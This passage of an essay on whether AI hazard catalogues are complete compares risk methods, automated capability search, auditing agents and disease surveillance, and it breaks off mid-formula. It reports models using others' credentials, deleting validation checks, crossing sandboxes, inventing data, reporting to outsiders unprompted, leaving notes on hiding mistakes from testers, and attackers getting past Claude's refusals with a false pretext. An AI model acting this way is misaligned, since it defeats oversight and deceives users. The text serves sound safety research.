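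*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies a quantitative engineering method to AI. An engineer can calculate how reliable a power grid is from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but a neural network has no comparable parts, and an AI system can fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, so their assessors sample the possibilities by working through a taxonomy with four top-level headings: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what a system can reach and use) and the areas of life that it affects.

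For each item in the taxonomy, assessors carry out a "bottleneck analysis". They hold everything else fixed, raise that item to its highest plausible level, and ask what new harms become possible. For the coding agent, they might imagine unrestricted network access or much better planning. This is a sensible way to prepare for a sudden jump in a familiar ability, because nobody has to predict the jump, but it doesn't examine abilities that are missing from the taxonomy.

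The assessors then put each scenario into one of six bands of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood. They can build up the likelihood in steps:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Multiplying invented values of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 gives 1 in 100,000. If each guess is ten times too low, the correct result is 1 in 100. Broad bands make the guesswork easier to see but don't remove it. When assessors disagree, they compare reasons and keep the highest estimate that survives the comparison. The first version of the accompanying workbook was an alpha release in early user testing, so there was no evidence yet that it helps people find more of the important hazards.

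Mylius tried STPA on an agent similar to the one in the example, which works inside an AI company and has access to its code and the web. He started from a published sketch of a safety case for such an agent and mapped the people, teams and programs involved. He found causes of hazards outside the model. Staff might delay shutting the agent down because a research deadline is close and the security team lacks the authority to insist, or a bug might stop a command from resetting the agent's memory, with nobody checking that it worked.

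The exercise shows that STPA produces entries of a different kind, but it can't show how many more hazards STPA catches, because the safety case was not meant to be exhaustive and Mylius studied a scenario on paper, not a running system. He also reports that two Google engineers spent five months part-time on an STPA of service reliability and found a number of defects. According to Google, finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

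Mylius also took his 18 starting hazards from a threat model that he assumed someone had already built. STPA can reveal unexpected routes to a loss, and he hopes that following them will sometimes uncover new areas of risk. But an analyst who never thinks of a kind of loss won't look for routes to it. So STPA also depends on a catalogue, though one of harms rather than capabilities. That catalogue should be easier to complete, because there are probably fewer kinds of severe harm than capabilities that could cause them.

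Ziosi and colleagues name five open problems in identifying AI risks. Developers concentrate on what models can do and pay less systematic attention to access, configuration and the people using them. HAZOP and STPA would help to fill that gap, and a company could adopt HAZOP quickly. The other four problems are harder to solve. Existing techniques capture complex interactions and unknown risks poorly. Incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract publicity, and can't contain an event without precedent. Few safeguards have been in use long enough for anyone to know how often they fail, and companies can get that record only by waiting. Developers also assess models early, while many harms appear only after other companies have built products on them.

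### The nuclear record

Nuclear engineers' decades of experience are a fair test of how complete a careful list of hazards can be. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, in which a team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen used event and fault trees to work out how two American reactors might melt down. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

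In its 1978 report, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis valued the method but thought the study greatly understated its own uncertainty. The group also pointed out that nobody can make a set of trees mathematically complete. An analyst can at most give good reasons to think that whatever is missing adds little to the risk.

About six months later, in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators believed the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

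The study had covered this kind of accident and found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk. But it was weak on operators' reasoning, because analysts at the time mostly modelled people who forget a step or act too slowly, and these operators deliberately did the wrong thing for what seemed a good reason. The catalogue entry was therefore too general to prepare anyone in the control room. STPA, which came decades later, has a category for exactly this error (a necessary action that stops too soon), but it is easy to identify the right category once the accident has happened.

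The commission's later guidance on risk assessment treats "completeness uncertainty" as a separate category. Analysts knowingly leave out some contributors to risk, and they can often estimate an upper limit for those. No calculation covers the contributors that nobody has identified. The regulator relies on safety margins and on defence in depth, meaning several barriers that don't all depend on the same assumption. For the coding agent, this would mean keeping live passwords off its machine even if no listed hazard required it.

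### Measuring what a list misses

Few studies have measured how many hazards these methods find. The *STPA Primer* claims that few of the traditional techniques have had a proper scientific evaluation, though it is a textbook for a rival method and so not a neutral source. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals.

Shebl and colleagues had two teams at English hospitals carry out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. They then compared the results with incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The sample is small, and reported incidents are an imperfect sample of what goes wrong. But the teams knew the process well, the incidents had already happened in their own hospitals, and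 a missed dose is an easy failure to think of. People listing what future AI models might do have none of these advantages, so 59% is more likely to overestimate than underestimate how complete their lists are.

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared SWIFT with a healthcare version of FMEA. Two matched teams of five from a London service for patients on a blood-thinning drug worked from the same diagram of tasks, with the same facilitators. The SWIFT team listed 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA team listed 72 in six hours. Less than half of each list appeared on the other, and neither overlapped much with the risks found through staff interviews and past investigations. The choice of method can't fully explain the difference, because in an earlier study by Shebl and colleagues two teams using the same method also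 shared only a small number of risks.

The overlap between two lists can be used to estimate how many hazards both teams missed. Ecologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose team A lists 40 hazards, team B lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team A found 20 of team B's 30, or two-thirds. If team B's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, team A found about two-thirds of the total too, so the total is

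40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the teams listed 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, which leaves about 10 that neither found.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many risks the London teams missed. If their lists had 30 risks in common, about the most that "less than half" of 61 allows, the estimated total would be 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146, compared with the 103 they listed. The true total could be quite different, because the teams used different methods and the researchers often found it hard to decide whether two entries described the same risk.

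The estimate depends on the teams working independently, and it is too low if they think alike. Suppose there are 60 hazards, but both teams learned from the same textbook and share 25 entries instead of 20. The estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 25 = 48. The teams have listed only 45 different hazards, five fewer than before, yet they would conclude that just three are missing when 15 are. If team A's list included everything on team B's, the estimate would be 40, the length of team A's list, and no hazards would appear to be missing.

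AI developers borrow from one another's frameworks and are in roughly this position. Mylius hopes that language models will take over part of hazard analysis, but that could make the problem worse if analysts at every company use similar models.

Even fully independent teams can't count hazards that neither could have conceived of. Suppose there are 40 hazards besides the 60 that neither team knows enough to list. The lists would still have 40 and 30 entries with 20 in common, so the formula would still give 60 when the true total was 100. Adding more teams with the same background would only make the 60 look more certain. The other 40 would begin to show up when someone with quite different knowledge joined in, or when an observer saw a system exhibit one of them.

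## The case for searching without a list before release

Testers who work from a list can test only for what somebody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to matter more as models become less like people. A language model trained on genomes as well as text might spot a biological threat that every biologist has missed, so no biologist would have written a test for it. Testers often bring out a hidden skill by fine-tuning the model on examples of it, but they have no examples of a skill that no human has.

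Some people who used GPT-4's base model (the version before OpenAI turned it into a chat assistant) to help with their writing reported that it identified them from the draft alone. A criminal could use this capability to connect an anonymous account to a name, but none of the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed covers it. The users noticed it because they were giving the model unusual things to do, although they weren't testing for anything.

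Advocates of open-ended search want developers to do this on purpose, and to write catalogue entries from whatever turns up.

### Experts without a checklist

In red teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually working within set categories. Stelling and colleagues use the term "open-ended red teaming" for attempts to discover risks, or routes to harm, that nobody has identified yet.

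Suppose a developer hires a virologist to test a model. In a category test, she asks it twenty questions about a known pathogen and grades the answers with a marking scheme, producing a score that the developer can compare with last year's. In an open-ended test, she gets the model, some tools and two weeks, and reports anything that surprises her. She might find that the model is mediocre on pathogens but can tell from a laboratory's equipment orders what the laboratory is secretly working on. That finding doesn't give the developer a score to compare, but it does identify a capability to add to the list.

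OpenAI made a finding of this sort when it tested GPT-4o in 2024. In rare cases, the model imitated the user's voice during a spoken conversation. OpenAI added a filter that ends the conversation if the model speaks in a voice that isn't approved.

Experts are expensive, though, and a virologist with two weeks can explore very little of what a general-purpose model can do. So researchers have tried to automate the search.

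### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, gave the job of thinking up tests to a language model, which they call the scientist. The model under test is the subject. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting, and shows the scientist a random sample.
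2. The scientist writes a new family of tasks as computer code, with instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty.
3. The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive. The scientist compares the new family with them and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times. Code checks any answer that is simply right or wrong, and GPT-4o judges the others. The archive records consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as failure modes.

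Each round adds to the archive, and each new proposal has to differ from what is already there, so the search moves into new territory without anyone choosing a direction.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. Over 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 new tasks, at about ten cents each. Software sorted them into 25 clusters, including puzzles, code, advanced mathematics and legal interpretation. The scientist could then write a report on the notable results in each cluster.

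Some of the results were surprising. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, a variant of "Einstein's riddle" that Lu and colleagues couldn't find online. It also failed at tasks that a child could do, such as doing three arithmetic operations in a row. Asked to reverse a sentence, capitalise each word and change "dog" to "cat", it did the first two but didn't replace "dog".

Lu and colleagues asked people to check a large number of the tasks. The participants considered 92.2% of them clear and valid, and their marking mostly agreed with the automated judge's, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision *P* (the share of the judge's passes that people also pass) and recall *R* (the share of people's passes that the judge also passes):

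F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For example, suppose the judge passes 100 answers, people accept 83 of those, and people also accept 10 that the judge failed. Precision is 83/100 and recall is 83/93, so F1 is 0.86. In this example, as in the real data, the judge passes slightly too many answers. Agreement in the real data was worse on tasks that people rated very difficult, where a new and dangerous ability would probably show up.

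None of the surprises that Lu and colleagues highlight was dangerous, and the design made a dangerous one unlikely. Each task was a single exchange of text, and the researchers sensibly barred the generated code from the internet and the file system. The search therefore could not have found an ability like the one OpenAI's model used to get into Hugging Face, which required many steps and network access. A search without a list still covers only the kinds of task its designers allow. Lu and colleagues recommend adding the method to existing safety tests, not replacing them, and suggest extending it to longer tasks in which the subject acts on its own.

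### Agents that look for misbehaviour

Anthropic and OpenAI have put more of their published effort into automated auditing agents, which are models that set up situations for another model and watch for bad behaviour. These agents look mainly for propensities.

With Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a paragraph describing a situation (a "seed instruction"). In one, a financial adviser's AI system finds a file showing that its owners will update it the next day to push high-risk investments on every client. An auditor model then improvises a conversation with the target model. It plays the humans, invents tools and their outputs, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach if the target refuses. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 scales. Most measure particular behaviours, such as deceiving the user, but one covers anything that looks misaligned.

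Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models and found that some models tried to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Researchers read the transcripts, guessed what was causing this, and varied the scenarios to check. Models tried to report more often when they were acting autonomously and when the organisation's leaders were implicated. They sometimes tried to report even harmless secrets, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean, and a fixed test in which every company was guilty would have missed this.

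Anthropic had built earlier agents for its audit of Claude Opus 4. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of them uncovered seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. The same agent also brought out what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, in which Claude drifts into talk of gratitude and cosmic unity during a long conversation with a copy of itself. This is a good example of a behaviour that nobody would have put on a list, though it is not much of a hazard. In 2025, Anthropic also used an agent to produce thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models, and was somewhat concerned about misuse and flattery of users in every model except o3.

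Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, is less open-ended. A researcher names a behaviour, and the tool generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. Bloom is useful after a search has found a behaviour to measure.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes the company's own auditing agents, which use considerable computing power to explore ways a model might misbehave. The agents change the task or the surroundings, observe the response, and adapt the next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job, deleting validation checks that were in the way, trying to cross the boundary of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and builds a new fixed test for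 it. The company plans to make this kind of auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

The four findings are more specific than OpenAI's fixed tests, but each fits a category those tests already cover, namely exceeding permissions, getting around restrictions or misleading users. The auditors therefore seem to have mainly added detail to the catalogue rather than new categories. This detail is still useful because engineers can act on "deletes validation checks that block its progress" more easily than on "takes improper actions".

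Researchers have also tested the auditors by giving them models with known faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties, that the models don't confess to when asked. Their auditing agent's success rate depended heavily on how they had implanted the behaviour, and extra training against confession made the behaviour harder to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an agent work together to audit five models. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones. The test was small, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

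All this is much better evidence about misbehaviour than about capabilities. An auditor that catches a model borrowing a password has shown that the model would do this, but anyone could have guessed that it was able to. Automated Capability Discovery looks for abilities, but only in harmless exercises. Neither line of work has yet produced a clear case of a search before release finding a dangerous capability that no catalogue contained.

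### What developers have promised

Developers' written policies contain very little about searching for unlisted risks. Of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, nine got 0% for identifying unknown risks and the other three got no more than 10%, which means they barely acknowledge the subject. Amazon and G42, an Emirati technology company, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and the chipmaker NVIDIA mentioned that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding them.

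OpenAI once went further. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it acknowledged that its list of risk categories was almost certainly incomplete and set up a dedicated workstream to find new ones. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored no longer included that commitment.

These scores rate what companies have committed to do, and what they actually do can be better. Stelling and colleagues knew that Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but they couldn't tell whether it was a lasting practice or an experiment that had ended, so they considered only the commitments in the company's framework. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company was evidently doing more than its score suggests. Still, when a release is running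 late, a company can drop a practice more easily than a published commitment.

Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, and in May 2026 it handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, so outsiders now control one of the main tools. In September OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). Employees flag incidents, and safety teams investigate and decide which to disclose. One of the first six reports concerned models that uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them, which a list-writer would be unlikely to think of. But OpenAI has promised only to report such behaviour once it has happened, not to search for it before release.

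The November agreements come closer to searching without a list. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's hope that they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Transluce is responsible for finding what is missing from OpenAI's alignment evaluations. But the four organisations will mostly assess misbehaviour, monitoring and safeguards, and none is assigned to look for new capabilities in general.

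### Where a search can go wrong

A model that invents tests may have the same blind spots as the model it is testing, especially if they are the same model. One example that Lu and colleagues highlight seems to show this. GPT-4o, as scientist, wrote a task that asks for a description of a solid object from its front, side and top views. The front view is a square 4 units on each side with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total height of 7, but the side view gives a total height of 5. On the most natural reading, no object fits both. GPT-4o, as subject, described a pyramid with a total height of 5 and didn't mention the conflict. Lu and colleagues present this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

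The usual reply is to bring in other models. When Lu and colleagues made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they got 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters, more than twice as many as before. Some were in areas that GPT-4o hadn't proposed, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as scientist gave much the same collection each time. Lu and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that the method is stable, but the Sonnet result shows that the collection was far from complete. Repeated runs of one model can share the same omissions, as can two hazard-analysis teams that learned from one textbook.

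Ratings also vary by judge. When Anthropic used five models in turn as auditor and judge, GPT-5 tended to rate OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Rotating the judges reduces that kind of bias, but it doesn't correct any assumption that all five share from having learned from much of the same human writing.

Anthropic also found that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so Petri works best when a person supplies a specific idea. The 111 seed instructions are therefore a list too, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. This list is looser than a set of fixed tests, because the auditor can depart from the seed and the judge can flag anything odd. But Petri will mostly not explore kinds of situations that no researcher has imagined.

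A search without a list also has no clear stopping point. After 5,000 rounds of Automated Capability Discovery, about 20% of new proposals were still passing the novelty filter, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run (1,330 of 5,000). At the 20% rate, another 1,000 rounds would add about 200 tasks. In practice the release date will end the search, and a developer who stops early can truthfully report that it found nothing alarming.

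Developers could fix a stopping rule in advance, such as continuing until 500 rounds in a row produce nothing that a reviewer considers dangerous. If each round had an independent chance *p* of a dangerous find, the probability of such a run would be (1 − *p*)^500, which falls below 5% once *p* is above about 0.6%. After such a run, the developer could be fairly confident that dangerous finds were rarer than 1 in 160 rounds. This holds only for the same searcher using the same method, so a figure obtained with GPT-4o as scientist would not apply to Sonnet or to a virologist. The estimate also isn't a rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that the results of OpenAI's audits likewise depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs.

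A better reply may be that a search can be useful without certifying that a model is safe. OpenAI uses its auditors to find problems and its fixed tests to measure them, so the search can be useful whenever it stops. But a developer who works this way can't treat a search that finds no problems as evidence that a model is safe to release.

The hardest objection to searching for capabilities without a list is that a tester may not recognise an ability that exceeds her own. Lu and colleagues answer that it is often easier to recognise a correct solution than to produce one. This is true when the tester doesn't have to rely on her own judgement to tell whether the solution works. A security expert can see that a model's attack has got into a machine even if she can't follow how it works. Checking a new toxin in the same way would mean making it, which is slow and might be dangerous. The effects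 of skilful manipulation could take months to appear. Open-ended search is therefore likely to be better at finding unlisted cyber abilities than unlisted biological or persuasive ones.

Even in cybersecurity, somebody has to propose a task that calls for the ability. Anthropic accepts that the auditor's skill limits what Petri can explore, and when a developer has just trained its most capable model, every other auditor it has is weaker. The developer could use the new model to search itself, but would then rely on the honesty and effort of the model it was trying to check. Later models may be better at inventing scenarios, but they would still miss some failures. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an OpenAI post, considers it inevitable that some "unknown unknowns" will appear only when a model meets the full range of real-world use.

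## The case for surveillance, and how AI differs from natural hazards

If some failures will appear only once people are using a model, as Sheahan expects, developers might do better to spend less on predicting them and more on noticing them early. Virologists have argued for nearly a decade over a similar choice between listing the viruses that animals carry and watching for the first people who catch one. The case for watching is strong, though only part of it applies to AI.

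### Looking for the next pandemic in animals

In 2009 the US Agency for International Development started PREDICT, a programme to find dangerous viruses in wildlife before they reached people. Teams in about 30 countries sampled bats, rodents, monkeys and other animals for viruses from families known to infect humans. The New York Times' *Scientists Were Hunting for the Next Ebola* (2019) puts the cost at about $207 million over ten years. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Pandemic prevention program ending after 10 years* (2020) says the programme identified 1,100 unique viruses, or nearly $190,000 per virus. The programme also trained 6,200 people and supported 60 laboratories.

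Its supporters then proposed the Global Virome Project, which would do the same on a far larger scale. *Predicting virus emergence amid evolutionary noise* (Geoghegan and Holmes, 2017) describes the project's aim as finding 99% of the animal viruses that could cause epidemics in people. *Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects* (Fonseca and Morel, 2023) puts the project's cost at $1.2 billion over ten years. The New York Times reported that an atlas of every animal virus would cost more than $3 billion.

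Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018), in *Pandemics*, urged governments to spend the money on surveillance rather than virus surveys. They accepted that surveys would teach scientists a lot about how viruses evolve, but expected them to help little in fighting outbreaks. Holmes and other colleagues explained why in two longer papers.

One reason is the number of viruses. Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes (2021), in *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?*, cite one estimate of 320,000 viruses in mammals and a later one of 40,000, of which 10,000 might infect people. Aatresh and Lipsitch (2025), in *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?*, quote another study's estimate of over 600,000 unknown viruses in birds and mammals that could infect people. The estimates of how many viruses could infect people differ by a factor of 60, so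 nobody can say how complete a survey is. Many of these viruses also evolve so fast that researchers would have to keep sampling them.

The known viruses are also a biased sample, because scientists mostly looked where there was already disease. In 2008, about 90% of the known fish viruses caused disease in fish. By 2020, researchers had sampled many healthy fish and knew of ten times as many viruses. Fewer than 20% of these caused disease, so an estimate based on the 2008 list would have greatly overstated how dangerous a typical fish virus is. Wille and colleagues found the same weakness in a tool that ranks animal viruses by their risk to people. The tool ranked one coronavirus 21st, although scientists had only fragments of its genome, all from a single study.

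Even a complete genome says little about whether a virus will spread. An outbreak grows if each infected host infects more than one other on average. That average, the reproduction number, is roughly

*R* = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious.

Suppose a dog flu has a 10% chance of spreading at each contact, and a sick dog is infectious for five days. In a shelter where each dog meets six others a day, *R* is 6 × 0.1 × 5 = 3, and the outbreak grows. Among pets that meet one other dog a day, *R* is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out, even though the virus has the same genome. Geoghegan and Holmes describe a similar pattern in a real flu that jumped from horses to dogs in the United States. It infected most dogs soon after they entered a shelter but never became established among pets.

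Past outbreaks are not much of a guide either. Maps of "hotspots", which showed where new diseases had emerged before, marked Mexico and Saudi Arabia as low-risk. A pandemic flu then emerged in Mexico in 2009, and the MERS coronavirus emerged in Saudi Arabia in 2012.

Aatresh and Lipsitch checked how often early discovery had helped. Of roughly 250 viruses known to infect people, they found 11 that scientists had isolated from animals or insects before the first cluster of human cases. Three of these (Zika, monkeypox and Rift Valley fever) later caused notable outbreaks, and the early discovery had not left anyone much better prepared. Scientists discovered Zika in 1947, almost seventy years before its epidemic in the Americas, but its catalogue entry gave no indication that an epidemic would follow, and there is still no licensed vaccine. PREDICT took more than 500,000 samples and found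 just one new virus known to cause disease in people. Its researchers found that one through surveillance, while helping to investigate a human outbreak.

Wille and colleagues would concentrate surveillance on places where people and animals meet, such as poultry farms, abattoirs, live markets and villages near bat roosts. The reason, according to *Mitigating Future Respiratory Virus Pandemics*, is that a virus in the airway of someone who works with animals is already known to pose some risk to humans. The infectious-disease doctor Amesh Adalja, in *Viral Cataloging ≠ Pandemic Preparedness*, would have clinics everywhere diagnose the specific causes of pneumonia, sepsis and brain infections. A clinic that investigates every unexplained pneumonia can detect a virus that no catalogue includes. KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance* quotes Holmes and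 his co-authors on the next step, which is to link genetic, clinical and contact data within days of detecting an outbreak.

### What the virus hunters reply

*The value of virological research in wildlife* (Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala, 2026) argues that Aatresh and Lipsitch set the bar too high by asking whether discoveries had led to vaccines. A vaccine can take many years, and nobody can measure how well it protects people from a virus that isn't circulating. Knowing about a virus early can help in smaller ways, such as checking diagnostic tests or warning farmers that a dangerous flu is spreading among migrating birds. PREDICT had some successes of this kind. Its teams found the Zaire ebolavirus in a bat that roosts in caves and mines, and a new ebolavirus in a bat that roosts in houses. They then produced a picture book showing people how to keep bats out.

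In *Reply to Lowen et al.*, Lipsitch and Aatresh (2026) point out that leading supporters of virus cataloguing had cited vaccines as a benefit. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lowen and colleagues concede that simply cataloguing potentially dangerous viruses probably has little direct benefit for public health at present, and Lipsitch and Aatresh see value in continuing to monitor animals for known threats such as bird flu.

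Fonseca and Morel argue from cost, citing an estimate that COVID-19 caused $16 trillion in losses, about 13,000 times the price of the Global Virome Project. On those figures, the project would pay for itself if it reduced the expected damage from one such pandemic by just 0.01%. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any other use of the money that had a small chance of helping, including the surveillance that Holmes and his co-authors want. The argument shows that governments should spend more on pandemics, but not which projects they should fund.

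Fonseca and Morel also classified 243 papers that cited the proposal and found 96 supporters and 13 opponents. Morel co-wrote the proposal, and the criteria for support were generous, because a paper could qualify by stressing the importance of surveillance for prevention, which Holmes and his co-authors also do. *Evolution of pathogen tolerance and emerging infections* offers better evidence for the defenders. It credits programmes like PREDICT with helping scientists isolate and classify the COVID-19 virus quickly. This was a real benefit, although it came after the outbreak had started.

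An AI developer's hazard catalogue lists kinds of danger, such as "cyber-offence", without specifying which model will pose them. PREDICT instead collected individual viruses without knowing which were dangerous. Automated Capability Discovery is closer to PREDICT, because it also collects individual examples without knowing which of them matter. Its tasks are easy to generate, though, and testers can rerun any that look worrying. Even so, if testers end up with thousands of skills that look harmless and have to guess which ones somebody could turn into a weapon, they face the same problem as the virologists.

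The virus debate also partly supports short lists. Between 2009 and 2022, the World Health Organization declared seven international health emergencies over viruses. Aatresh and Lipsitch count five that involved viruses doctors already knew, and the other two came from well-studied families. A short list of known threats would therefore have covered most of the emergencies, and the world mainly lacked preparation. But doctors could write such a list because they had many earlier outbreaks to learn from. AI developers have hardly any comparable disasters to learn from, so they have to rely much more on reasoning about what could happen.

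### Watching models in use

Anderljung and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. They describe an "unexpected capabilities problem," in which dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. They add that developers find it hard to prevent misuse of a released model, and that models can spread rapidly, which lets people get around the safeguards. Unexpected capabilities are a good reason to keep monitoring a model after release, but once it has spread, people may be able to do little about the dangers they find.

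They propose disclosure rules, monitoring and whistleblower protections so that regulators can see what developers are doing. They also suggest that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next. This would make surveillance more useful, because a new ability would be more likely to appear first in a weak form, while there was still time to respond.

Surveillance's great advantage over testing is the number of users. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), reports that ChatGPT gained a million users in five days. If each had spent ten minutes with it, that would be about 167,000 hours of use, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one tester. People discovered some very odd behaviour. When two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined "distribute" instead. The fault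 was harmless, but no tester working from a list of hazards would have looked for it.

Most users don't tell the developer what they find, and no company's staff could read millions of conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic described a tool called Clio that addresses this problem. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts can browse the groups without reading the conversations. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

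Clio can find patterns that nobody specified in advance. In one case it revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to generate spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a filter that checked conversations one at a time would have missed the network. But a pattern has to recur before it forms a group, so a person who finds a way to get help with a pathogen and uses it once is unlikely to show up.

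The best-known success of this kind of monitoring came in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. In November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the agent to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a few. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

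Developers had listed cyber-offence as a hazard for years, but Anthropic learned from this case that attackers were already using it in real operations, how much of the work they could hand over to the model, and how they got round its refusals. A catalogue writer could use these findings to replace a vague heading with a specific description. Some security researchers complained that the report gave too few technical details for outsiders to check it, which also made it less useful to other defenders. The organisations that the attackers had already broken into got no advance warning.

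A developer sees only what its own customers do. If a group plans an attack with one company's model and writes the code with another's, each company may see only half of a pattern that would be alarming as a whole. This is one reason to make companies report incidents to a central authority. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report. A developer has two days if a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California's SB 53 gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious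 injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

These rules mostly apply after something bad has happened. California's definition includes one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But a developer that discovers a worrying new ability before anyone gets hurt will often have no incident to report. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because there are many more of them than crashes, and a regulator that waits for AI accidents will learn much more slowly than one that also collects near misses.

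OpenAI's voluntary misalignment reports of September 2026 partly fill that gap. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that, while answering questions about earnings in a California county, found an exposed access key online and used it without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it invented them. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model repeatedly added instructions for later versions of itself on hiding mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. Other models used an internal software repository as a message board. Engadget reports that OpenAI had been publishing such disclosures less often than it wanted, and that it expects the new framework to speed them up. Even one such report can be enough for another developer to write a new test. But OpenAI chooses which incidents to publish, so outsiders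 can't use the reports to work out how common such behaviour is.

### How a model differs from a virus or an earthquake

The case for surveillance is strongest when prediction is hopeless, as it nearly is for wild viruses. But testers of AI models have several advantages over virologists.

AI researchers can start a thousand copies of a model from the same state, give each a slightly different task, and see what changes the result. If one copy does something alarming, they can put another in the same situation. A virologist can experiment on a virus only after finding it, and can't rerun the events that led to the first human infection.

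Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the finished model can break into a server, testers can test the checkpoints to find roughly when it learned to. They may find that it could already do half the task a month earlier, and add that half to the tests for the next model. Virologists rarely have such a record. By the time they study a new human virus, its immediate ancestors have usually disappeared, and in most cases nobody knows which animal it came from.

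The most important difference is that a developer can hold back a model until testing is finished, whereas nobody can postpone a virus. A company also releases only a few major models a year and knows in advance which ones they will be, so the number of models to test is mostly not a problem. The number of possible capabilities still is, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do.

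In other respects, natural hazards are easier to deal with. Seismologists can't say when or where the next large earthquake will strike, but they know very well how often earthquakes of each size occur. The Gutenberg–Richter law states that

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*,

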